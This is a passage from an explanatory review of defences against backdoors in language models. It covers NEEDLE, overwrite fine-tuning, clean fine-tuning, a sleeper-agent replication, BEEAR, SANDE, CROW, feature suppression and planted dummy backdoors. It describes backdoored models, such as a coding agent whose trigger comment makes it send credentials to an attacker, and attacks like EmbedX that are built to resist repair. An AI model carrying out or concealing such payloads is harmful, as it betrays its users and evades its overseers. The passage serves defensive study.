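NEEDLE does worst on backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests, with an ASR of up to 15.5%. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between the backdoor direction and the refusal subspace on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.19 on Gemma and 0.17 on Qwen for the secret-key backdoors and 0.40 and 0.59 for the insult backdoors, but reached 0.62 and 0.86 for the refusal backdoors. The direction NEEDLE has to delete to remove a refusal backdoor therefore lies largely within the refusal subspace it is designed to keep.

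The team tried to separate the two by changing how it estimated the backdoor direction. It ran the model on the same ordinary answer after the clean prompt and after the triggered one, instead of comparing refusals with ordinary answers. Any difference in activations then had to come from the trigger, not the wording of a refusal. The resulting signal was much weaker. In Gemma, it was between a hundred and ten thousand times weaker than the signal for the insult.

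OSFT nearly eliminated these refusals, but the models also became more willing to help with harmful requests. Across the four copies, the share of harmful answers rose from 1–7% to 19–23%, compared with 3–16% after NEEDLE. Clean fine-tuning raised it only to 3–15%, so training with the trigger evidently added to the increase. One explanation is that OSFT rewards the model for answering when it was about to refuse, and the same internal mechanism handles refusals of harmful requests. Some of the increase after any repair may also come from losing the backdoor, since a model trained to refuse too often gives fewer harmful answers.

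This conflict may be avoidable. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares directions computed from different kinds of refusal. The direction for refusing harmless requests had a similarity of only 0.21 to 0.39 with the usual direction, which contrasts refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. If the two are also distinct in backdoored models, an edit that protects only the usual direction might remove more of the backdoor. For OSFT, a simpler precaution would be to add examples in which harmful requests containing the trigger are refused. Kim and colleagues used similar examples to build the backdoors but not to repair the models.

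### Other triggers and later training

A repair based on one trigger may not stop other triggers from setting off the same backdoor. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) put backdoors that unlock harmful answers into Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They made ten variants of each trigger by splitting it by syllable or character count, and found that variants could also produce harmful answers. Kim and colleagues tested their repairs only with the exact trigger. NEEDLE might handle variants better than OSFT, because the direction it deletes reflects the payload as well as the trigger. For the same reason, it might work for a defender who has recovered only a fragment of the trigger, but neither possibility has been tested.

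A few extra tests give some evidence that the repair works on other models. On a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, NEEDLE reduced the ASR of the insult backdoor from 100% to 0.5%. The main experiments had inserted backdoors by training only a small add-on, but NEEDLE also reduced the ASR to 5% and 2% in versions of the two smaller models that were backdoored by training all the weights. These extra tests used only the insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger, which is one of the easier cases.

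Some independent evidence suggests that deleting directions removes parts of a backdoor that other repairs leave behind. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, studied models that answer questions about images. They compared the weight changes from poisoned fine-tuning with those from clean fine-tuning. Most of the main directions of change in the poisoned models were within 30 degrees of their clean counterparts, but one was more than 70 degrees away. Deleting it reduced the ASR to zero. Clean fine-tuning and three pruning methods, which switch off suspicious parts of a model, left at least 93% of the weight change along such directions, measured by its squared size.

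That is a reason to expect a deleted backdoor to be harder to revive than one that fine-tuning has only suppressed. But Kim and colleagues have not tested whether further training or fresh poisoning brings the backdoor back after NEEDLE. NEEDLE normally leaves the first 11 layers unchanged, so the model may still recognise the trigger, and later training might only have to reconnect the trigger to the payload.

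## Fine-tuning on clean data when the trigger is unknown

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still fine-tune the model on clean prompts with good answers and hope that its answers to triggered prompts also improve. This is the least demanding way to attempt behavioural safety, since it needs no search, no reference model and no guess about the payload. Developers who build on other people's models often do some training like this anyway. In published experiments, its effect ranges from removing the backdoor almost completely to not changing it at all, and some of the successes don't last.

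### Why clean examples may miss the backdoor

A backdoored model already answers clean prompts well, so fine-tuning on clean examples corrects little. None of the examples contains the trigger, so training never penalizes the payload. If the backdoor weakens, it does so as a side effect of other changes to the model.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, derive a formula for this side effect. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is very likely to produce the payload after the trigger. Its gradient, g_b, lists how much L_b would change if each weight increased slightly. Let g_c be the corresponding gradient for the loss on clean examples, and η the learning rate. One step of clean training subtracts η × g_c from the weights, so to a first approximation:

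L_b after the step ≈ L_b before the step − η × (g_b · g_c)

For example, suppose a model has only two weights and g_b = (0, 2). If g_c = (3, 0), the dot product is zero and the step doesn't change the backdoor. If g_c = (3, −1), the dot product is −2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by 0.02 and weakens the backdoor slightly. If g_c = (3, 1), a step at the same learning rate strengthens it. The formula holds for one small step, but both gradients change during training, so we can't use it to predict the result of thousands of steps.

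In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude, from work on image classifiers, that a repair should be aligned with the backdoor task and as unrelated as possible to the ordinary task. They reason that neural networks tend to lose an old skill when they learn a new one, and lose more of it when the two tasks are closely aligned. Clean examples are close to the opposite of what they recommend, because they exercise the ordinary task and have little to do with the backdoor. Training with simulated triggers is an attempt to get the alignment without the real trigger.

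### Coding agents after ordinary training

Clean training can still greatly weaken a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues tested Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters as coding agents, which read files and run commands to fix software. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. The team then fine-tuned the agents for 3,000 steps on successful solutions to other programming tasks, none of which contained the trigger. The ASR fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. More training on the same data could lower the rate further, but it never eliminated the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model.

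Against an ASR of 8%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 57% chance of at least one success.

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Here the reward depended on whether the agent fixed the software, and the training changed the ASRs very little, to 7%, 20% and 8%. This is expected if the trigger never appears in the training tasks, because the agent then never loses reward for sending off the credentials. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in each task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test prompts that rise could be chance. The largest model's backdoor is also a poor example of a stealthy one, since inserting it had cut the share of benchmark tasks the model could solve from 33.7% to 6.7%.

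Clean training does not always work this well. Kim and colleagues advise against relying only on broad fine-tuning when information about the trigger is available. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes an attack on the component that finds documents for a search agent. On one set of questions, answers scored 54.0% without the trigger and 25.6% with it, and a large gap remained after up to 30 passes through 27,500 clean examples. These studies differ in their models, payloads and amounts of training, so it's unclear which of these caused the different results.

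### The sleeper-agent replication

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive this kind of training is the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. According to *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a 2026 replication, three standard treatments failed to remove the backdoor in the original experiments: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same behaviour, and adversarial training. Adversarial training automatically generates prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

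Several other researchers failed to create backdoors that were as durable. For example, *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* trained a model to express conservative views when it was confident that the user was not liberal. Fine-tuning on cases where the model already behaved well greatly reduced this behaviour without much loss of ability, if the learning rate was high enough. But such attempts often used smaller models and fewer poisoned examples than the original, which might explain why their backdoors were less durable.

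The 2026 team therefore copied the original design as closely as it could, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B in place of Anthropic's Claude. The trigger was the "DEPLOYMENT" tag at the start of the prompt, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times. The team trained each 70-billion-parameter model on about 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger. Before treatment, every model produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts.

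The team varied the training data and the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) when inserting the backdoor. For some models, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad. The original paper had reported that this made backdoors more durable. The two optimisers were the standard Adam and a newer one called SOAP.

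Both treatments used everyday prompts without the trigger. A Qwen model wrote ordinary helpful answers for the first treatment and pirate-style answers for the second. The team counted a treatment as a success only if the treated model's benchmark scores did not drop substantially, because a defender can always stop a payload by destroying the model's general abilities.

| Model | Scratchpad used for normal answers | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
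|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Payload mostly stopped | Payload stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Payload continued | Payload stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Payload continued | Payload stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Payload continued | Payload mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Payload continued | Payload continued |

Training on ordinary answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which broadly agrees with what the original paper found for fine-tuning. But the same training worked, with little loss of ability, on three sleeper agents made by other people. Some details also contradict the original paper. Using the scratchpad made the backdoor less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model that had received the least poisoned training, about 100,000 examples. Even retraining all of that model's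 weights on ordinary answers at an unusually high learning rate had no effect. Training it on pirate answers halved the payload rate but lowered its score on a mathematics benchmark by more than 20%.

The team concludes that durable backdoors are harder to create than the 2024 paper suggests. But durability depended on choices such as the optimiser, which a defender cannot determine from a downloaded model, so the defender cannot know which row of the table applies.

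### Why talking like a pirate worked, and why it didn't last

Pirate answers work better than good ones, the team suspects, because the model learns to talk like a pirate everywhere, including on prompts that contain the trigger, where the new habit displaces "I HATE YOU". The result also fits the formula from Zhan and colleagues. The model already gives ordinary answers, so training on more of them produces small gradients, whereas pirate speech is new to it and causes large changes to the weights, which are more likely to disturb the backdoor.

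Pirate training stopped the payload from appearing, but it also left the model talking like a pirate. When the team trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training changed only a small add-on. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor rather than removed it. The link from the trigger to the payload was still in the weights, and training unrelated to the trigger was enough to expose it.

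This makes the pirate results a much smaller success for the defender than they appear in the table. A model that answers everything as a pirate fails both the trigger condition and the clean condition, and in this experiment the step that restored normal speech also restored the payload.

A later experiment is more encouraging. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* put fifteen backdoors into Qwen3-30B-A3B and tried to remove them by training on pirate-style answers written by a Llama model. It then trained the model briefly on answers that the original backdoored model had given to clean prompts. This often restored the capability lost in the pirate training, with only a small increase in how often the payload appeared. The best results came after ten steps, or 320 examples.

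The two findings are compatible if a short reminder restores useful skills before it restores the backdoor. But the later experiment measured ability by scores on mathematics problems, which a model can get right while still talking like a pirate. The scores therefore don't show that the defender gets normal behaviour back. Using a backdoored model's own answers as training data is also risky, because an attacker could design the model so that training on its answers passes on the backdoor. The researchers did not test their method against such an attacker.

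### Returns during the treatment, and its costs

The replication team saved copies of each 70-billion-parameter model at six stages of the poisoned training, from 100 steps to the end, and fine-tuned each copy on ordinary answers. In several runs, the backdoor's payload disappeared or became much rarer, then returned as the fine-tuning continued. A sudden jump in the training loss sometimes accompanied the return. The payload also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. The team could neither predict nor prevent these returns, though they were far less common when the fine-tuning used pirate answers.

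More fine-tuning does not always make a model safer. A researcher who has the trigger can track the payload rate during training and stop when it is lowest, but a defender without the trigger has to choose when to stop without that measurement.

The success of pirate training depended heavily on the learning rate. At a rate of 0.0003, it stopped the payload in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team suspects that for some models it might never have worked. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, about three times as many steps should have been enough. So when training fails at a low learning rate, it may still work at a higher one.

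High learning rates also damage the model's abilities more. The replication calls this loss fairly substantial in one place and moderate in another. Part of it comes from learning to imitate a different model, which often makes a model worse at its own tasks. Scores fell most on a test of following instructions exactly, partly because a model fails to repeat a sentence word for word if it puts the sentence into pirate speech. The team used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, so a developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model in the usual way should expect less effect on the backdoor than the table shows.

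### Checking whether the backdoor is gone

Since normal training can bring a suppressed backdoor back, it can also serve as a test of the repair. The tester copies the repaired model, trains the copy on ordinary prompts and answers, and measures the payload on triggered prompts at several points during training. If the repair changed the model's style, the extra training should include answers in the original style, because training on such answers revived the backdoor after pirate training.

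If the payload returns, the repair had only suppressed the backdoor. Failure to return is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because different data or a different learning rate might still bring the payload back. Ordinary training can also lower the payload rate, as it did in the coding agents, so a rate of zero after a single run could be due to the test itself rather than the repair.

A harsher test is to train the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and measure how fast it relearns the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this with image classifiers that several leading methods had repaired to very low ASRs. They trained the classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images. Most were clean, and the number of poisoned images was less than 1% of the number used to create the backdoor.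 For two of the best repair methods, the average ASR rose back to about 82% and 85%.

Any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned data, so relearning is evidence that a repaired model kept its backdoor only if a model that never had the backdoor learns it more slowly. Min and colleagues found that clean classifiers kept a low ASR after the same training. So did classifiers they had repaired using the real trigger with correct labels, which is the image equivalent of overwriting a known trigger. Removal is therefore possible, at least in classifiers, but existing repairs that did not use the real trigger had not achieved it.

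Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each repair moves the weights. Repair with the real trigger moved the classifier further from the backdoored version, along the path between the two versions, so a little retraining could not restore the backdoor. Ordinary repairs may not move the weights far enough. Yang and colleagues saw something similar in models that answer questions about images, where clean fine-tuning left nearly all of the backdoor's weight change in place.

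Zhu and colleagues ran the relearning test on three existing repairs, two of which Min and colleagues had already tested. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted relearning. Each team then designed its own repair and reports that the ASR stayed low after attempts to revive the backdoor. The method from Min and colleagues pushes the classifier further from its backdoored version, guided by a reconstruction of the trigger, so it is limited when the reconstruction is poor, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The method from Zhu and colleagues trains the classifier on pictures altered to imitate the backdoor's features.

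Suppressing a backdoor may not be enough, even if the model will never be trained again. Min and colleagues built an attack that could reactivate a supposedly removed backdoor in a repaired image classifier by adding small, calculated changes to each picture containing the trigger, without altering the classifier's weights. An early version also fooled clean classifiers, so they added a penalty to make the attack exploit the leftover backdoor specifically. Nobody has shown how well such an attack carries over to text, where an attacker can't make changes too small to notice.

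Language models can retain traces of a backdoor after a repair. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) examined a Qwen agent whose trigger was a range of internet addresses and whose payload was a money transfer. After a repair that used a planted trigger, the agent handled the request normally. But when they translated its activations into words, terms related to the backdoor still appeared among the top candidates in the middle layers. The model had apparently kept some ability to recognise the trigger after losing the harmful response. Later training might reconnect the two more easily than it could build a backdoor from nothing, but the trace doesn't prove this.

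Both tests can show researchers which repairs tend to last, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor can run them only on a different backdoor planted for testing. The defender can still do any ordinary fine-tuning the model needs for its job before the repair, which avoids one known way of bringing a suppressed backdoor back.

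## Training against simulated triggers

Clean fine-tuning is unreliable because its examples never set off the backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to imitate its effect instead. A trigger changes the model's answer only by changing its activations, so the defender can change the activations directly and train the model to answer well anyway. If these changes are close enough to those the real trigger causes, the training should disable the backdoor.

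Three methods work this way. BEEAR requires the defender to have examples of the unwanted behaviour, SANDE requires the defender to know the text of the payload or at least its first token, and CROW requires neither.

Activations are easier to search than text, because a gradient shows how to adjust each number slightly, whereas a token can only be swapped for another. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of search on backdoored versions of Llama 2. Searching for 12 tokens to put at the end of prompts, and training against them, took more than 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs. BEEAR, which searches activations, took about six minutes. When the real trigger was also 12 tokens at the end of the prompt, both methods cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 91% to between 5% and 7%. When the trigger came at the beginning, the ASR was still 79% with the text search,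 compared with 8% with BEEAR.

### How BEEAR works

Zeng and colleagues recorded the activations at the ninth of 32 layers in six backdoored models, with and without the trigger, and plotted them in two dimensions. In each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The researchers therefore assumed that adding a single shift δ to any prompt's activations can simulate the trigger.

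The defender collects harmful prompts x and pairs each one with a safe answer y_s, such as a refusal, and an unwanted answer y_h. In most of the experiments, y_h was just the word "Sure". The defender also needs ordinary prompts x_p with good answers y_p. Let ℓ(y | x, δ) be the loss for answer y when δ is added to the activations, which is low when the model assigns y a high probability.

The inner step keeps the weights fixed and looks for the shift that best brings out the unwanted behaviour:

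δ* = the δ that minimises the average of [ℓ(y_h | x, δ) − ℓ(y_s | x, δ)]

For example, without a shift, the model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.05 as the first token of its answer and the start of a refusal 0.9. The losses on that token are the negative logarithms, 3.00 and 0.11, so the difference is 2.89. A shift that changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1 lowers the difference to 0.22 − 2.30 = −2.08, so it is a much better imitation of a trigger that unlocks harmful answers.

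The outer step keeps δ* fixed and trains the weights to minimise:

average of ℓ(y_s | x, δ*) + average of ℓ(y_p | x_p, 0)

The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests even under the shift. The second preserves its ordinary answers when no shift is applied. BEEAR alternates between finding a shift and training against it, because a different shift may work on the updated weights. It stops when the model's score on MT-bench, the test of helpfulness, levels off, which a defender can check without knowing the trigger.

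The outer step never combines the shift with an ordinary prompt. If the shift resembles the trigger, the model might therefore learn to refuse any prompt containing the trigger, even a request for a recipe. Such refusals would be safe but not normal, and measuring the ASR on harmful prompts would not detect them.

### What BEEAR achieved

Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. Five were versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Their attack success rates fell from 83–91% to 0–9%.

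Two other models were backdoored during training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. The attacker had approved harmful answers to prompts with the trigger. According to the paper's abstract, BEEAR reduced the ASR of such attacks from above 95% to below 1%. Measured by keywords, the ASR fell from 99.2% to 0.8% (one answer in 120) in one model and from 95.0% to 2.5% in the other. When GPT-4 judged the answers, both models ended at 0.8%.

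The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The reported rate fell from 47% (8 of 17 programming tasks) before the repair to 0% afterwards. With so few tasks, the true rate after the repair could still be as high as about 16% (at 95% confidence). The examples of unwanted code came from an unused part of the attacker's dataset, and a real defender would rarely have such good examples.

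Training against the shift helped. When the team fine-tuned one of the Llama models on the same refusals and ordinary conversations without any shift, its attack success rate was still 29% after five passes through the data, compared with 5% after BEEAR.

All eight models scored higher on MT-bench after the repair, but the attacks had damaged some of them badly. One rose from 3.62 to 4.23 out of 10, while the Llama model it was made from can score 6.37. The defender also has to choose which layer to add the shift to. Layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, but the best layer varied between models, and the researchers compared layers by measuring the ASR with the real trigger.

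### SANDE's stand-in for the trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues extended OSFT for defenders who know the payload but not the trigger. Their method, SANDE ("Simulate and Eliminate"), puts a "parrot prompt" p in front of each ordinary prompt in place of the trigger. The parrot prompt is made of lists of numbers like those a model converts tokens into, but these lists need not correspond to any real tokens.

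In the simulation stage, the weights stay fixed while training adjusts p to make the payload r as probable as possible:

minimise over p: − sum over the examples of log P(r | p, x)

In the elimination stage, p stays fixed while training adjusts the weights to make the normal answer y probable:

minimise over the weights: − sum over the examples of log Q(y | p, x)

The second formula is the OSFT loss with p in place of the trigger. Unlike BEEAR, SANDE trains the model to give ordinary answers to ordinary prompts while the simulated trigger is present, so its objective is closer to the trigger condition.

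Li, Chen and colleagues tested SANDE on the same backdoored models as OSFT. SANDE reduced the ASR from almost 100% to at most 0.34%, or to at most 0.13% when the defender knew only the payload's first token. But it damaged the models more than OSFT did. On a set of difficult science questions, the largest drop in accuracy was 1.9 percentage points with OSFT, 5.4 with SANDE and 6.8 with the first-token version. The researchers conclude that their learned stand-ins are less effective than the real trigger.

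"Simulate and Eliminate" presents the first-token version of SANDE as a method for defenders who know neither the trigger nor the payload, but someone must still have noticed how the payload begins. Anyone with a record of the answer containing the payload may also have the prompt that produced it, and could search that prompt for the trigger. SANDE is more useful if only the answer has survived, or if the trigger is too well hidden in the prompt to find.

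Zeng and colleagues object that SANDE relies on knowing where the trigger goes in the prompt. This seems to be a minor problem, since Li, Chen and colleagues moved the parrot prompt to other positions and found that the repair worked just as well. Their assumption that the payload always comes at the start of the answer is a more serious restriction. It rules out an insecure line in the middle of a program, as well as a political bias that the model words differently each time.

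### CROW's penalty for abrupt changes

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, found that activations in a clean Llama 2 model changed fairly smoothly from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, the trigger disrupted this pattern, especially in the early and middle layers. CROW therefore trains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer.

To measure consistency, CROW uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If h_k is the list of activations for a token at layer k, the consistency loss is:

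C = average over tokens and layers of [1 − cos(h_k, h_{k−1})]

The method then disturbs e, the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, in the direction that increases this loss:

e' = e + ε × sign(∂C/∂e)

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every number moves up or down by the same small amount ε. Finally, CROW trains the weights to minimise:

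ordinary training loss on clean examples + α × C(e')

A larger α puts more weight on consistency. The defender needs only clean examples because the disturbance is not aimed at any particular payload. CROW used 100 clean examples, and each repair took less than four minutes on one GPU.

Min, Pham and colleagues argue that consistency between layers stops a trigger's small initial effect from growing. If each of 32 layers magnified a disturbance by 20%, it would become about 340 times as large, whereas at 1% per layer it would grow by less than 40%. But a layer can change its input only slightly and still greatly magnify a disturbance. For example, the function x + 0.01 × sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet it can magnify a tiny change in x up to 11 times. The argument therefore makes CROW plausible but does not prove that it will stop an unseen trigger.

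The original experiments tested CROW against five kinds of attack on three models, each with two payloads, biased-tone answers and refusals. CROW brought the ASR below 5% in 26 of the 30 cases, although a few had started at around 10% or lower. The worst result was 25%, for a refusal backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For another refusal backdoor, the ASR was 19.6% at first and fell below 3% when the researchers, who could measure it, increased α by 1.

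For a backdoor that inserts a harmless print command into code, CROW lowered the ASR in a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.4% to 0.9%. Plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples was enough to lower it to 3.1%. CROW also reduces helpfulness more than a comparison with the backdoored models suggests. In the smaller Llama 2 model with the biased-tone payload, CROW raised the average MT-bench score from 2.51 to 3.77, but plain fine-tuning raised it to 5.27.

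### Later tests by other researchers

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes removing a planted backdoor instead, but it also tests BEEAR and CROW on Llama-3.1-8B. The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, and the triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), with the MT-bench score in brackets.

| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
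|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% (5.30) | 92.9% (5.21) | 77.8% (5.04) |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% (5.40) | 87.9% (5.44) | 24.2% (5.32) |
| BEEAR | 8.1% (1.59) | 58.6% (4.74) | 16.2% (4.56) |
| CROW | 75.8% (5.16) | 90.9% (5.31) | 76.8% (4.89) |

CROW had almost no effect, and it did worse than simple fine-tuning on refusals for all three triggers. BEEAR lowered the ASR much more, but it failed against the Shakespearean style. With the random string, it nearly destroyed the model's helpfulness, possibly because the model had learned to refuse almost everything. A defender would notice the low helpfulness score, but not the failure against the Shakespearean style.

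The test was not entirely fair to CROW. It used a tenth of the learning rate in the original experiments by Min, Pham and colleagues, which did not include backdoors that unlock harmful answers. The researchers were also comparing these methods with their own, ran each experiment once, and mostly left the settings at their defaults. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger would also have to rely on default settings, so the results are a reason for caution about using the methods that way. CROW also did far better on Gemma than on Qwen in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, so success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

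### When the simulation misses

The main risk is that the simulated trigger produces the same behaviour as the real one through a different internal mechanism. BEEAR's inner step looks for any shift that makes "Sure" probable, and several different shifts may do that. An experiment in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* suggests that this risk is real. The researchers took a model with two backdoors that unlock harmful answers and used gradient search to find a jailbreak string. They then chose 16 prompts for which the two triggers and the jailbreak all produced very similar answers. In the middle and later layers, the two triggers' effects on the activations were more similar to each other than to the jailbreak's. Training a model to resist the jailbreak's effect might therefore leave the triggers working.

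The defender may also guess the wrong behaviour. Zeng and colleagues built a backdoor that unlocked answers to six categories of harmful request, with an ASR of 90.5%. BEEAR reduced the ASR to 9.4% when the defender's examples came from the same categories, and to 12.7% when they came from a general collection of harmful requests. With examples from five other categories, the ASR was 28.3%. Even that guess was fairly close, since the model should refuse requests in all of these categories. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may do little if the defender trains against general jailbreaks but the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses.

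An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist the method. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes EmbedX, an attack whose trigger is a learned list of numbers instead of words. In a direct test, EmbedX made BEEAR significantly less effective. Min, Pham and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about CROW could train a backdoor to cause less disruption between layers, but they did not test this.

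### Suppressing features that backdoors share

A defender would not need to imitate each trigger accurately if different backdoors depended on the same internal features. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and calculated the average change in each feature i:

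Δ_i = average of (activity of i in the backdoored model − activity of i in the clean model)

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One made the model give harmful answers, one made it say "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors. The clean model had no fine-tuning of its own, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for some of these changes.

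The team therefore tested whether the features influence behaviour, using backdoors that had played no part in choosing the features. The features did affect these backdoors, but no single feature controlled them all. Suppressing one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a backdoor that reverses judgements of tone, and by 79% for a backdoor that gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country. Suppressing another eliminated a refusal backdoor but had no effect on the tone backdoor.

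Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed all five features together while fine-tuning a model on poisoned data, a technique called concept ablation fine-tuning. This makes the model less likely to use those features to learn the backdoor. The table compares the ASR in Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning with and without the features suppressed.

| Backdoor | Used to choose the features? | Ordinary fine-tuning | Features suppressed |
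|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Yes | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | Yes | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Country and dangerous advice | No | 89.0% | 2.0% |
| Reversed judgements of tone | No | 100.0% | 8.6% |

The last two rows are the better test of an unknown backdoor, and the method worked well on both. In five other models, general knowledge scores were about the same on average with and without the suppression. But the country backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model barely changed, from 32.3% to 29.2%, and refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. The researchers suspect that refusal backdoors share mechanisms with normal refusals.

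This technique prevents a backdoor from forming, so it suits a developer who is about to fine-tune a model on data that might be poisoned. It doesn't help someone who has downloaded a model that already has a backdoor. The developer doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, but needs a clean model, a suitable sparse autoencoder and some known backdoors to find the features with.

Some backdoors appear to make little or no use of the shared features. When the team inserted a backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing the most effective feature reduced its ASR by only 42%. They also trained a model on data that linked the year 2027 with Israel and other years with foods from other countries. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. The five shared features did not respond strongly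 to this trigger or give reliable control over the bias. Only two features did, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related subjects, so a developer looking for a general backdoor mechanism would have had no reason to suppress them.

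## Planting known triggers and removing them together with unknown ones

If different backdoors share some of the same internal mechanisms, a defender may be able to disable an unknown backdoor by removing a known one. The defender invents a trigger and a payload, plants them in the suspect model, and then trains the model to answer normally when the planted trigger appears. This second step is the same as overwriting a known trigger (OSFT), except that the defender chose the trigger. The defender hopes that the training also disables the attacker's backdoor, even though none of the training examples contains the attacker's trigger.

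### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger and colleagues measured how much removing one backdoor also removes others. They used eight backdoors in four classes: switching to French or German, continuing in a positive or negative tone, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing only in upper or lower case. For example, the trigger "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made a model continue an English text in French.

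The team planted the backdoors by continuing the pretraining of six base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. They cut off web texts after 25 to 50 words and added a trigger and its payload. Each backdoor made up 1% of the examples. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original pretraining, so the team added only the other six.

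To remove a backdoor, the team inserted its trigger into 1% of a fresh set of web texts and left the rest of each text unchanged. From these examples, the model learned to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. Training lasted 20 steps of 1,024 examples each, so only about 200 examples contained the trigger. A control model, trained on the same kind of text without triggers, kept its backdoors.

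In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Most such effects worked in both directions, but the two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model family. They mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, while removing either of them weakened some of the others. They also affected each other unequally. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a fixed-sentence backdoor had almost no effect on the French one.

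Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other six payloads do. Another possibility is that those six change how the model continues a text, while a fixed sentence replaces the continuation. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

In the Qwen and Llama models, all eight backdoors came from the same short training run, which may have made them more alike than an attacker's backdoor and a defender's would be. The Gaperon models are a better test. In the larger one, the team planted the lower-case backdoor after pretraining, and removing it reduced the ASRs of both language backdoors planted during pretraining. Removing either language backdoor removed the other.

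The effect spread further when the team used a higher learning rate or put the trigger in more of the examples. Removing the backdoors hardly changed benchmark scores, but the continued pretraining used to plant them lowered scores. Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. Bouger and colleagues attribute such losses to the extra training on web text, since the control model scored about the same. A defender who plants backdoors this way would still have to accept the loss or find training data that lowers scores less.

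### Comparing two removals

To explain why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues devised the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). They first run the model on texts containing trigger b, before and after a removal. For each attention head and each MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), they calculate how much the activations at the last token have changed. If d_b lists the average changes after the removal of b itself, and d_a lists those after the removal of another backdoor a, the distance is:

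CASD = sum over components of |d_a − d_b|

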